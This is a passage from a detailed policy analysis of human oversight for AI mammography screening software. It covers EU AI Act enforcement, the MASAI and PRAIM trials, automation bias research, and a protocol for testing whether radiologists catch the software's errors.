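That rule covers only the data used to train the system. If the auditor finds that one hospital attached diagnoses to the wrong patients in the training data, the company has to correct or remove those examinations, retrain the model and apply again. If the same fault affects only the test data, the company can correct the labels and repeat the test with the existing model. If the test data contain too few cancers in one group of women, retraining would not help.

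Under this rule, if the agreed limit is 1% and 1.2% of the "cancer" labels are wrong, the company has to retrain even if the software did very well on clean test data from new hospitals. It would be more honest to set the limit carefully beforehand and enforce it than to overlook a small excess, as a notified body might be tempted to do. A company that expects trouble can check its own labels before it applies.

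Once a system is on sale, the AI Act's general procedure under *Article 79* requires a supervisor to evaluate it if there is sufficient reason to suspect a risk. If the system breaks the rules, the company gets at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the company does not act adequately, the supervisor can impose a provisional ban in its own country and must notify the Commission and the other states. The ban counts as justified if neither the Commission nor another state objects within three months.

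Nobody could collect new mammograms, retrain a model and test it again in 15 working days. A supervisor of a hiring tool would therefore usually have to take the tool off the market and let the company repair it afterwards. This deadline probably doesn't apply to medical devices, because device law applies instead of the act where it already has an equivalent procedure, and the MDR requires only that problems be corrected within a reasonable period.

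A supervisor can also act against a high-risk system that complies with the act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. Under *Article 82*, the company must then remove the risk within a period the supervisor sets. This power would matter if a dataset met every limit on the acceptance sheet but the software still missed too many cancers in one group. Device law also lets a supervisor act against any device that poses an unacceptable risk.

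A provider that breaches its main duties can also be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. As with the fines for misleading information, the limit is the higher figure for large companies and the lower one for small and medium-sized companies. Since July 2026, the lower limit has also applied to small mid-caps. A start-up with a turnover of 2 million euros could be fined at most 60,000 euros, less than the cost of the audit.

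Companies fear that an audit will end in withdrawal, but withdrawal also affects hospitals. Suppose a hospital that screens 20,000 women a year has let the software replace the second of its two radiologists. If the supervisor withdraws the software, the hospital needs a radiologist to do 20,000 more readings a year, which at one minute each takes more than six hours a week. A supervisor that knows hospitals cannot provide those hours will hesitate to withdraw even a bad product, so hospitals should have to show in advance how they would manage without the software.

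## Designing human oversight of a clinical AI system

A hospital that uses the mammography software must decide which of the software's results a radiologist will check, and whether the radiologist will see the software's answer first. The European Commission's *Article 14* leaves both choices open. The options differ widely in cost, and one common option, checking only the scans the software flags, cannot catch a cancer in a scan it didn't flag.

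### Which results to check

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three positions for the overseer. A human in the loop approves each decision, a human on the loop steps in when something looks wrong, and a human over the loop reviews overall performance. These terms do not specify whether the overseer forms an opinion before seeing the software's answer, which matters a great deal in radiology.

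The table compares four oversight designs for a hospital that screens 20,000 women a year, 120 of whom have cancer. The assumptions are that the software finds 108 of the cancers and falsely flags 5% of the healthy women, and that each reading takes one minute.

| Design | Radiologists' hours a year | Delay | Errors it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist reviews every result | 333 | Every woman waits for one reading | Missed cancers and false alarms, unless the software's answer sways the radiologist |
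| One radiologist reviews flagged cases only | 18 | Only flagged women wait | False alarms only |
| One radiologist reads every image without seeing the software's answer | 333, plus about 120 for discussing cases | Every woman waits for a reading, and some for a meeting | Missed cancers and false alarms |
| One radiologist later reviews 400 random examinations | 7 | None | Patterns of error, often too late for the woman concerned |

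The 120-hour figure is based on the hospital discussing as many cases as German screening centres do. In those centres, one suspicious reading is enough to send an examination to a consensus conference of at least three radiologists, and about 12% of examinations go to conference.

Reviewing only flagged cases takes little staff time because nobody looks at the other 18,898 examinations. But 12 of those show cancers that the software missed, and even an excellent radiologist cannot find them without seeing the examinations. A hospital should choose this design only if tests have already shown that such misses are acceptably rare.

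The random sample is even weaker at finding missed cancers, since 400 examinations a year would include a missed cancer only about once every four years. It is better at revealing a rise in false alarms after a hospital replaces a machine. To study missed cancers, the hospital should review the images of women whose cancer appeared between screenings. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call this kind of work systemic oversight. They argue that a hospital often needs it alongside real-time oversight of single results and a compliance layer that enforces rules and contracts.

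The case for independent reading is that people who have seen an answer tend to notice the evidence that supports it. Experiments on automation bias have measured this tendency. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which radiologists could not see the software's results. One radiologist and the software, working separately, found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0 to 9%) and recalled 4% fewer women for further tests. The disadvantage of independent reading is that the radiologist gets no help from the software while reading.

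### When checking reduces errors

Overseers correct some errors and introduce others. Suppose the software makes 500 errors in 10,000 cases. An overseer catches 200 of the errors (40%) but wrongly overrules 190 of the 9,500 correct results (2%). That leaves 490 errors, 300 missed and 190 introduced, which is only 10 fewer than if nobody had checked.

If *e* is the software's error rate, *c* the share of errors that the overseer catches and *w* the share of correct results that the overseer wrongly overrules, the error rate after checking is:

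e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

This is lower than *e* only if:

e × c > (1 − e) × w

The error rate times the catch rate must exceed the correct rate times the wrongful-override rate. In the example, 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.020, which barely exceeds 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019.

| Software errors in 10,000 cases | Errors caught | Correct results overruled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 40% | 2% | 490 |
| 500 | 60% | 2% | 390 |
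| 500 | 40% | 1% | 395 |
| 200 | 40% | 2% | 316 |
| 200 | 40% | 0.5% | 169 |

Halving the wrongful overrides helps almost as much as raising the catch rate from 40% to 60%, but training hospital staff only to be suspicious of the software may increase both the catch rate and the wrongful overrides. Better software also makes it harder for the overseer to improve results. If the software makes 200 errors instead of 500, the same overseer does more harm than good, and would have to catch 98% of the errors to break even.

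The rule compares the performance of the overseer and software together with that of the software alone. A hospital should also compare it with how its radiologists perform without the software, since 490 errors is no improvement if they used to make 450. Gaube and colleagues define synergy as people and AI together doing better than either alone, and treat it as the most demanding form of effective oversight.

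The rule also gives every error equal weight, which is wrong for screening. Suppose a radiologist checks the 18,898 examinations that the software did not flag, finds 4 of the 12 missed cancers and needlessly recalls 1% of the healthy women, or 189. The total number of errors rises by 185, but many doctors and women would accept about 47 needless recalls for each cancer found. To account for this, the hospital can multiply each side of the rule by the harm that one error of that kind causes.

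### MASAI and PRAIM

Two large European studies have tested different ways of combining radiologists and software in breast screening. In MASAI, a Swedish trial, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

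*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,915 women. The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers not detected at a screening but diagnosed before the next one, or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did.

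Diagnostic Imaging (2026) listed a reduction in interval cancers among its key takeaways, but the confidence interval includes an 18% increase, and the researchers said the trial was not large enough to show superiority. The evidence on sensitivity is stronger. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* cites earlier results from the trial, in which AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without AI, and reduced reading work by 44%. For the hospital with 20,000 women, that would mean about 22,400 readings a year instead of 40,000.

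The German PRAIM study kept two radiologists for every examination. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 461,818 women at 12 sites. The software tagged more than half of the examinations as normal, and radiologists could see this tag before they read the images. For the most suspicious examinations, the radiologist read the images first. An alert called the safety net appeared only if the radiologist judged them unsuspicious, and the radiologist could then accept or reject it.

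Radiologists who used the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 in the group without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8%). They recalled slightly fewer women, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3, a difference that could be due to chance.

In MASAI, random assignment determined which examinations were read with AI, so any other differences between the groups are due to chance. In PRAIM, radiologists chose case by case whether to use AI. Some used the AI viewer for examinations tagged normal and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first lacked a useful zoom function. This made the groups different from the start, and the researchers had to change their analysis plan.

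PRAIM corrected for the difference by giving more weight to examinations that could equally well have ended up in either group. Before the correction, the AI group had a higher recall rate than the comparison group, 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4. Afterwards, its rate was slightly lower. Simulations and several alternative analyses supported the method, but they cannot rule out a difference that nobody recorded. Some of the researchers were also affiliated with Vara, the company that makes the software. MASAI is therefore better evidence that AI caused the improvement, while PRAIM shows how radiologists behave when they can choose whether to use AI.

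PRAIM also shows that checking the software's "normal" results can lead to many needless recalls. In the AI group, radiologists sent 8,032 examinations tagged normal to a consensus conference and recalled 1,905 of the women, of whom 20 had cancer. That is about 94 needless recalls for each cancer found. The safety net led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or fewer than two needless recalls per cancer. Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That claim is probably too strong, because the second radiologist might have noticed some of them.

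The comparison is not quite fair to the radiologists, since the alerts appeared only for the most suspicious images, but it suggests that software may be more useful for checking radiologists than radiologists are for checking software. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower. Nobody could yet count the cancers that both the software and the radiologists had missed, so the radiologists' true catch rate is unknown. Follow-up of two to three years is meant to identify those cancers, and should also help to show whether radiologists were right to reject 1,156 of the 2,233 alerts they saw.

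It is also unclear how many of the extra cancers needed treatment. In PRAIM, more than half of the increase came from cancers confined to the milk ducts, some of which would never have become dangerous. In MASAI, most of the extra cancers were small and invasive.

Both studies tested a combination of people, software and working rules, so a hospital cannot assume that the results will hold if it changes one of them. In the comparison of software versions, the version used in MASAI gave the highest score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. Under MASAI's reading rule, a single radiologist would have read about one in eight of these cancers with the older version and about one in fifteen with the newer one. A software update can therefore change the amount of human oversight even if the reading rule stays the same.

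### What must exist before launch

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that overseers are effective only if they can change what happens (causal power), know enough about the situation and the possible responses (epistemic access), can concentrate and carry out a decision (self-control), and want to reduce the risk (fitting intentions). The table applies these four conditions, along with the duties in Article 14 and the European Commission's *Article 26*, to the mammography software.

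| Needed before launch | What the hospital should have ready | Condition it serves | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named overseers | A rota with a trained radiologist and a deputy for every session | Epistemic access | Article 26(2) |
| Protected time | Hours in the rota for reading, discussion and breaks | Self-control, epistemic access | Article 26(2), at most by implication |
| Written authority | A signed statement that the overseer may reject any result and stop the system without a manager's consent | Causal power | Articles 14(4) and 26(2) |
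| Interface | Current and earlier images, the software's marks, and its known weaknesses | Epistemic access | Article 14(1) and (4) |
| Logs | The radiologist's first opinion, the software's result and version, the final decision and the times | Epistemic access for later reviewers | Article 26(5) and (6) |
| Escalation route | A senior radiologist for disputed cases, a safety officer for patterns, and contacts at the company and the supervisor | Causal power | Article 26(5) |
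| A way to work without the AI | Radiologists who can take over, and a rule for the cases already waiting | Causal power | Implied by Articles 14(4) and 26(5) |

Protected time is what a hospital is most likely to neglect, because the software is sold as a way to save time. Article 26 requires "necessary support" for overseers but does not mention hours. In PRAIM, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others. At those speeds, reading 20,000 examinations a year once each takes about 280 hours. A manager who planned only from the 16-second median for normal examinations would allow 89 hours, too few for proper checking.

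*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for focusing on providers and so not adequately addressing how design and context cause automation bias. The provider can use its manual to warn radiologists about the bias, but only the hospital can prevent them from having to read 100 images an hour at the end of a shift.

The six-month legal minimum for keeping logs is too short here, because a missed cancer may not come to light for two years. The hospital should keep its logs until it has checked the women's records against the cancer registry after the next screening round. Without them, nobody can tell whether the software missed the cancer or the radiologist dismissed a correct alert.

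The stop button has a similar weakness. Sterz and colleagues distinguish false options, such as a broken button, from real options that are unattractive. A hospital that has no one to read the waiting mammograms may keep the system running even if the button works.

Fitting intentions have little direct equivalent in the law, which regulates what people do, not what they want. A hospital can still avoid creating bad incentives. For instance, it should not make a department head the overseer if their bonus depends on a low recall rate. Sterz and colleagues also warn that overseers who must write a report each time they reject a result may accept results they know to be wrong. The hospital could ask the radiologist for a short reason whether they agree or disagree with the result. Requiring a second opinion before a recall is different, because it reduces wrongful overrides. *Design Considerations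 for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that a motivating and satisfying job may make good intentions more likely, which is a reason not to leave one person watching a screen all day.

The Spanish AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding guide that recommends a team of clinicians, technicians, lawyers and auditors, and training that ends with an assessment. The guide also refers to prEN 18229-1, a European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight that was still under development in December 2025.

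### When doctors sign without reading

Doctors can sign off on a system's output without reviewing the case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that the American health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to compare diagnoses with lists of the tests and procedures it would pay for. When they did not match, the system passed the claim to a company doctor to sign the denial. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said the company's doctors could sign 50 denials in about ten seconds without opening a patient's file.

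Cigna disputed the report. It said that the system did not use AI, that it sped up payment for routine procedures, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care because of them. These points matter for judging the harm, but signing a denial without seeing the file is still not a review. The doctors had causal power because they could reject a denial, but they lacked epistemic access without the file. Speed alone does not prove neglect, since a radiologist may need only 16 seconds to look at an obviously normal mammogram and make a decision.

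Since January 2025, California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120) has barred health insurers from letting AI or other software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified health professional must make that decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own medical history and circumstances.

In effect, the law requires review of flagged cases only, because insurers can still approve claims automatically. That makes sense for insurance, where a wrongful denial harms the patient, who can be expected to notice it. In screening, the dangerous error is a falsely reassuring result, and a woman who receives one has no reason to question it. California's law also sets no minimum review time and does not require insurers to measure how often their doctors disagree with the software. An insurer could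 comply by having a doctor skim each file and approve nearly every denial.

### Whether oversight rules protect flawed systems

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, others leave the final decision to a person, and the strictest demand "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches, because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. For example, American judges often overrule risk scores that recommend releasing a defendant, and treat Black defendants more harshly when they do.

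The argument's more original claim is that such policies can do harm even when everyone follows them. A promise of human oversight makes it easier to introduce a system that nobody would trust on its own. If the system then causes harm, its makers and the managers who bought it can blame the person who used it. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the technology and the police chief blamed the investigators, even though the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

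The mammography company could use the same defence. It could advertise its software as better than radiologists, and then point to the radiologist's signature when the software misses a cancer. Green argues that an unreliable system should be improved or abandoned, not given an overseer. Agencies should have to show in writing that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works, and the public should review and approve this justification before the system is used.

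Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence is mixed but think it is too early to give up on oversight. They cite cases in which people caught a system's errors, and designs that help, such as asking for the overseer's own opinion first. Green also acknowledges one such case, in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania corrected many errors in a risk score. Sterz and colleagues think the four conditions make it possible to tell good oversight from bad. This answers the claim that "meaningful" oversight has no definition, but it does not meet Green's demand for proof. They leave open how much of each condition is enough, so an overseer could seem to meet all four and still fall below the break-even point.

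*The Human Oversight Fallacy* takes a position between the two, calling oversight a necessary safeguard but finding that the current concept rests on doubtful assumptions about human judgement and institutional responsibility. The layers of oversight proposed by Gaube and colleagues also move some responsibility from the individual to the organisation. This brings them closer to Green, whose criticism concerns only the person judging a single result at the moment of decision.

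Medicine can also provide the kind of evidence that many of the government systems in Green's survey lacked. MASAI showed that radiologists with AI did at least as well as two radiologists without it. This is good evidence that people and algorithms can work well together, but it does not show that the radiologists corrected the software's mistakes. The benefit may have come mostly from the software directing their attention to the right images.

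Green's own framework might even support less oversight in screening. Green recommends relying mainly on the algorithm where it has proved trustworthy and the decision needs little human discretion. Identifying clearly normal mammograms may meet those conditions, but deciding with a woman whether to treat a small cancer in the milk ducts does not.

The critique is most convincing where a rule treats the overseer's presence as proof of safety. Articles 14 and 26 come close to this, because neither expressly requires anyone to measure how well oversight works. A hospital could still publish how often its overseers catch the software's errors and how often they wrongly override it, alongside the software's sensitivity. If its radiologists caught only a tenth of the errors, the company would find it much harder to argue that they became responsible for the others by signing off.

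## Testing before deployment whether overseers catch errors

To measure how often its radiologists catch the software's errors, a hospital has to test them on cases where it already knows the software is wrong. Watching them work is not enough. In the earlier example, the software misses 12 cancers a year among the 18,898 examinations it does not flag, and nobody knows at the time which 12. Researchers who have run such tests found that doctors often follow wrong advice, even if they are experienced or have had training in AI.

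### How often doctors follow wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment closest to the mammography system. It asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggestion that was supposedly from an AI system, though no AI was used. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

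| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps overstate the harm of wrong advice because they compare it with correct advice rather than no advice, so they include the help radiologists got from correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, since the system was simulated and 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. Choosing the wrong category also doesn't always mean missing a cancer.

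Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues could measure the harm more directly in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) because their 457 clinicians also judged some cases without AI. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and estimated how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points (95% confidence interval 7.2 to 15.5). Based on these figures, AI advice would still help on average if fewer than about one prediction in five were biased in this way.

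AI errors can mislead doctors even when consulting the AI is optional. In a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of them, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that this half scored 14.0 points lower than the other (8.3 to 19.7), averaged over all six cases. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. The model is now outdated, but the researchers inserted the errors themselves, so its quality matters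 little to the result.

Newer studies differ on how much experience and expertise protect clinicians from following AI errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, which had only nine readers, false alarms from the AI changed the ratings of inexperienced readers but not those of very experienced ones. In a fetal ultrasound study from July 2026, readers followed the AI on 70% of the abnormalities it missed and 76% of its false alarms (*AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*). Participants in a pilot study, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, although they trusted these less than the correct ones. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026) contrasts this with a study of 223 dermatologists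 who relied little on AI advice, whether correct or incorrect. A hospital therefore cannot learn from published studies how often its own radiologists will catch the AI's errors.

### Whether people and AI do better together

In the ultrasound study, AI assistance still raised the readers' AUROC from 0.69 to 0.90. Doctors can follow most of a system's mistakes and still do better with it than without it, though they may do worse than the system alone.

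*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments across many fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The effect is small, but its confidence interval excludes zero. The finding is sometimes misreported as showing that people did worse with AI than without it.

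According to MIT Sloan, combinations of people and AI were most likely to succeed where people working alone outperformed the AI. A person who is better at the task can more often tell when to disagree with the AI. People are less likely to have that advantage as AI improves, and the experiments predate current models. The analysis also covers many tasks outside medicine, so its results support testing the mammography team but don't predict how the team will perform.

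Medical evidence is similar. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Yet the doctors and AI together were not clearly better than the AI alone. The paper also cites meta-analyses in which doctors with language models outperformed doctors without them on average, though the results varied widely and many of the studies had a risk of bias.

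*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) offers a simple explanation for such results: a second reader improves safety only by succeeding where the first fails. Suppose the software's 12 missed cancers are all faint shadows in dense tissue. A radiologist who finds 90% of cancers overall might find only two of those 12. The hospital therefore needs to know how well its radiologists do on the cancers the software misses, because their overall accuracy is a poor guide to that.

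### Why rare errors are easy to miss

People miss more of what they are looking for when it rarely appears. Jeremy Wolfe, a vision researcher, and his colleagues asked people to search images for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether experts at work also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the routine screening of 14 breast radiologists at an American hospital. This raised the share of examinations with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an inserted case. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted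 cancers. Six of them later read only these 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, so half the cases had cancer, and they missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were clearly visible.

The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers, because the radiologists in the laboratory knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, which makes the rarity of cancer the more likely cause of the difference in performance. For a hospital planning a test, the cause hardly matters, because a laboratory score can be much better than performance at work in either case.

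Overseers may miss rare errors for several reasons. People who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before reporting something. Their attention also drifts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues consider this the main cause, based on an experiment with 60 members of the public (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, 2026).

About one in 1,600 of the examinations that the mammography software does not flag shows a cancer, a far lower rate than in any of these experiments. If the company halved the number of misses, radiologists would have even less reason to expect one. AHRQ, an American health research agency, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when AI rarely makes mistakes, a problem also seen in drivers who supervise automated cars. Radiologists get plenty of practice at rejecting false alarms, because about 90% of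 the examinations that the software flags are of healthy women. A test that mixed the two kinds of error could therefore give a good average even if radiologists caught few of the missed cancers.

### Tests that already exist

Makers of medical devices already have to test whether people can use their products safely. The 2016 version of the FDA's guidance on human factors recommends having at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users perform the critical tasks in realistic conditions, including rare situations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. If a problem affects one user in ten, the chance that at least one of 15 participants encounters it is 1 − 0.9^15, or 79%.

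A test with 15 participants works well for finding design flaws such as a badly placed button, but it gives only a rough estimate of how often overseers catch errors. Even if all 15 participants succeed, up to 18% of users could fail (at 95% confidence). The FDA deliberately chose a small test. According to slides from the National Academies, a study designed like a clinical trial would need hundreds or thousands of participants.

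Two of the FDA's rules are worth copying. Some time should pass between training and testing, because people forget what they have learned. If participants make serious mistakes, the manufacturer must show with new data that more training works, not just promise to provide it. The FDA issued a new version of the guidance in August 2026. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance* that separate guidance from May 2026 lets the maker of a modified device give reasons instead of new test results if it has objective evidence that the existing safeguards still work. A supervisor should be wary of this substitution for mammography software, since an update can change which cancers it misses.

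Simulation can test overseers under working conditions that a simple reading test leaves out. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, physicians saw six simulated intensive care patients with sepsis and received safe or unsafe AI recommendations. They examined a mannequin and reviewed each patient's data, and an experimenter playing the nurse then asked for a prescription. Colleagues had tried out the cases beforehand and agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe ratings. Without this check, a hospital may count a reasonable disagreement as a missed error.

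Simulations can also expose problems that a questionnaire would not. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Between 13 and 15 of the doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors, and they sent 35 to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025).

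Nuclear regulators go further and test the whole control room. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance, NUREG-0711, describes integrated system validation, in which crews use a full-scale simulator to work through normal operation, equipment failures and accidents. The test team sets criteria in advance and measures how the plant responds, the crew's workload and their understanding of the situation. A hospital could run a smaller version in which its radiologists, safety officer and IT staff work through a session where the software attaches results to the wrong women. This would show whether anyone notices, whom they call, and how long it takes to stop the system. But a few such sessions cannot establish how often an individual radiologist catches a cancer the software missed.

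Airports come closest to continuously measuring whether overseers catch errors. Many countries require a system called threat image projection, which inserts an image of a gun or explosive into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. These images serve as seeded errors, and a screener who spots one learns immediately that the object was fictitious. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that screeners in the United States have to take further training if their monthly results fall below a set standard.

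### How many seeded errors are enough

Suppose the hospital wants evidence that a radiologist catches more than 80% of the cancers the software misses. If the true catch rate were exactly 80%, the chance of catching all of 14 seeded errors would be 0.8^14, or 4.4%. Catching all 14 therefore supports a rate above 80% at 95% confidence. A test with only 13 seeded errors would be slightly too small, because the chance of catching them all would be 5.5%, above the 5% threshold.

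This test is short but unfair to good radiologists, because they fail if they miss a single error. The hospital can allow some misses if it seeds more errors. The table uses the same binomial calculation as the label samples.

| Seeded errors | Misses allowed | Passes if the true catch rate is 80% | Passes if it is 90% | Passes if it is 95% | Hours of reading if 1 examination in 100 has a seeded error |
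|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 4% | 23% | 49% | 23 |
| 22 | 1 | 5% | 34% | 70% | 37 |
| 30 | 2 | 4% | 41% | 81% | 50 |
| 50 | 5 | 5% | 62% | 96% | 83 |

The last column assumes one minute per examination. Six radiologists would need 500 hours to take the longest test, more than the 333 hours a year it takes to read every examination once. The hospital can shorten the test by making errors more common in it, but the radiologists will then be more alert than they are at work.

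A test result applies only to the person tested. If the hospital divided 14 seeded errors among six radiologists, each would see only two or three. A radiologist who catches half of all errors would have a 25% chance of catching both of two, and colleagues' good results could hide that person's poor performance. If all six take the 14-error test separately, with no misses permitted, and each catches 95% of errors on average, the chance that all six pass is only about 1%. With 50 errors and five permitted misses, that chance is 79%.

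Whether overseers know they are being tested can matter more than any of these choices. Evans and colleagues found that radiologists caught 88% of cancers in the laboratory and 70% at work. A radiologist with these rates would pass the 50-error test about 44% of the time in a laboratory, but less than once in 1,000 attempts if the hospital could measure ordinary work. Seeding more errors doesn't remove this difference, because it only makes the laboratory figure more precise.

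### A protocol for the mammography system

Suppose the hospital has six radiologists who will each review the software's results, including those it does not flag. The following test takes each of them about 17 hours, or 100 hours in total, which costs 15,000 euros at the rate assumed for the audit.

1. Set the limits before anyone reads an image. Each radiologist may overlook at most five of 50 missed cancers. The hospital also sets the largest acceptable share of healthy women whom a radiologist recalls although the software was right not to flag them.

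2. Collect real errors. The 50 cases should be cancers that the software did miss, with proof from a biopsy. The company's test data contain only about 24 such misses, so hospitals will have to pool their cases or ask a public body to keep a shared set. The hospital could instead hide the software's flag on cancers that it found, but these are probably easier to see, and the result would be too good.

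3. Have a separate panel confirm that each cancer is visible. No overseer can catch one that does not appear in the image. The hospital should publish how many cases the panel excluded, because a catch rate of 90% for visible cancers may be only 50% for all those the software misses.

4. Mix the errors with ordinary work. Each radiologist reads 1,000 examinations. Besides the 50 missed cancers, the list contains 50 cancers that the software flagged, 45 false alarms, and 855 healthy women whom it correctly left unflagged.

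5. Reproduce the working conditions. The radiologists use the normal viewer, with earlier images and the usual interruptions, in ten sessions of 100 examinations. Some sessions take place at the end of a shift. At least a day passes between training and the first session, and nobody learns the results until the last one is over.

6. Score each kind of error separately. The break-even rule needs both the catch rate and the wrongful-override rate. If a radiologist recalls 9 of the 855 healthy women, the wrongful rate is about 1%, with an interval from 0.5 to 2%.

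7. Compare with reading alone. The radiologists read a subset without the software, at least six weeks apart from the first reading so that they remember fewer images. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used a gap of that length. If a radiologist finds 45 of the 50 cancers alone but only 35 when the software marks them as normal, the software's answer is probably causing the difference.

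8. Act on failure. A radiologist who fails may retrain and take the test again with new cases, but only once before the hospital assigns someone else. If most of them fail, the fault probably lies in the design. The hospital should then change the way people and software work together, for instance by having radiologists read before they see the software's answer.

Cancers appear in 10% of these examinations, compared with 0.6% in real screening, so passing is weak evidence that radiologists perform well at work. Failing is much stronger evidence that they perform poorly, because they fell short even under conditions that favoured them.

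### Which remedies work

To help overseers catch errors, designers most often propose explaining the AI's predictions, but the evidence that this works is poor. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, half of the clinicians saw image-based explanations with the AI's predictions. With the biased model, their accuracy fell by 9.1 points, compared with 11.3 for predictions alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that some of the explanations plainly showed the model using irrelevant details, such as low bone density. In another experiment, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with AI and explanations. The gain from adding explanations was not statistically significant, as *Which explainable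 AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports.

Having radiologists read the scan before seeing the AI's answer has a better rationale because it preserves an independent opinion, though they may still abandon that opinion afterwards. In a 2026 study, trainee radiologists read mammograms and then saw the AI's result. Some changed their BI-RADS category because the AI pointed out something they had missed, and others because they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason (*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*). The hospital can check its logs of first opinions to see how often radiologists abandon a correct one.

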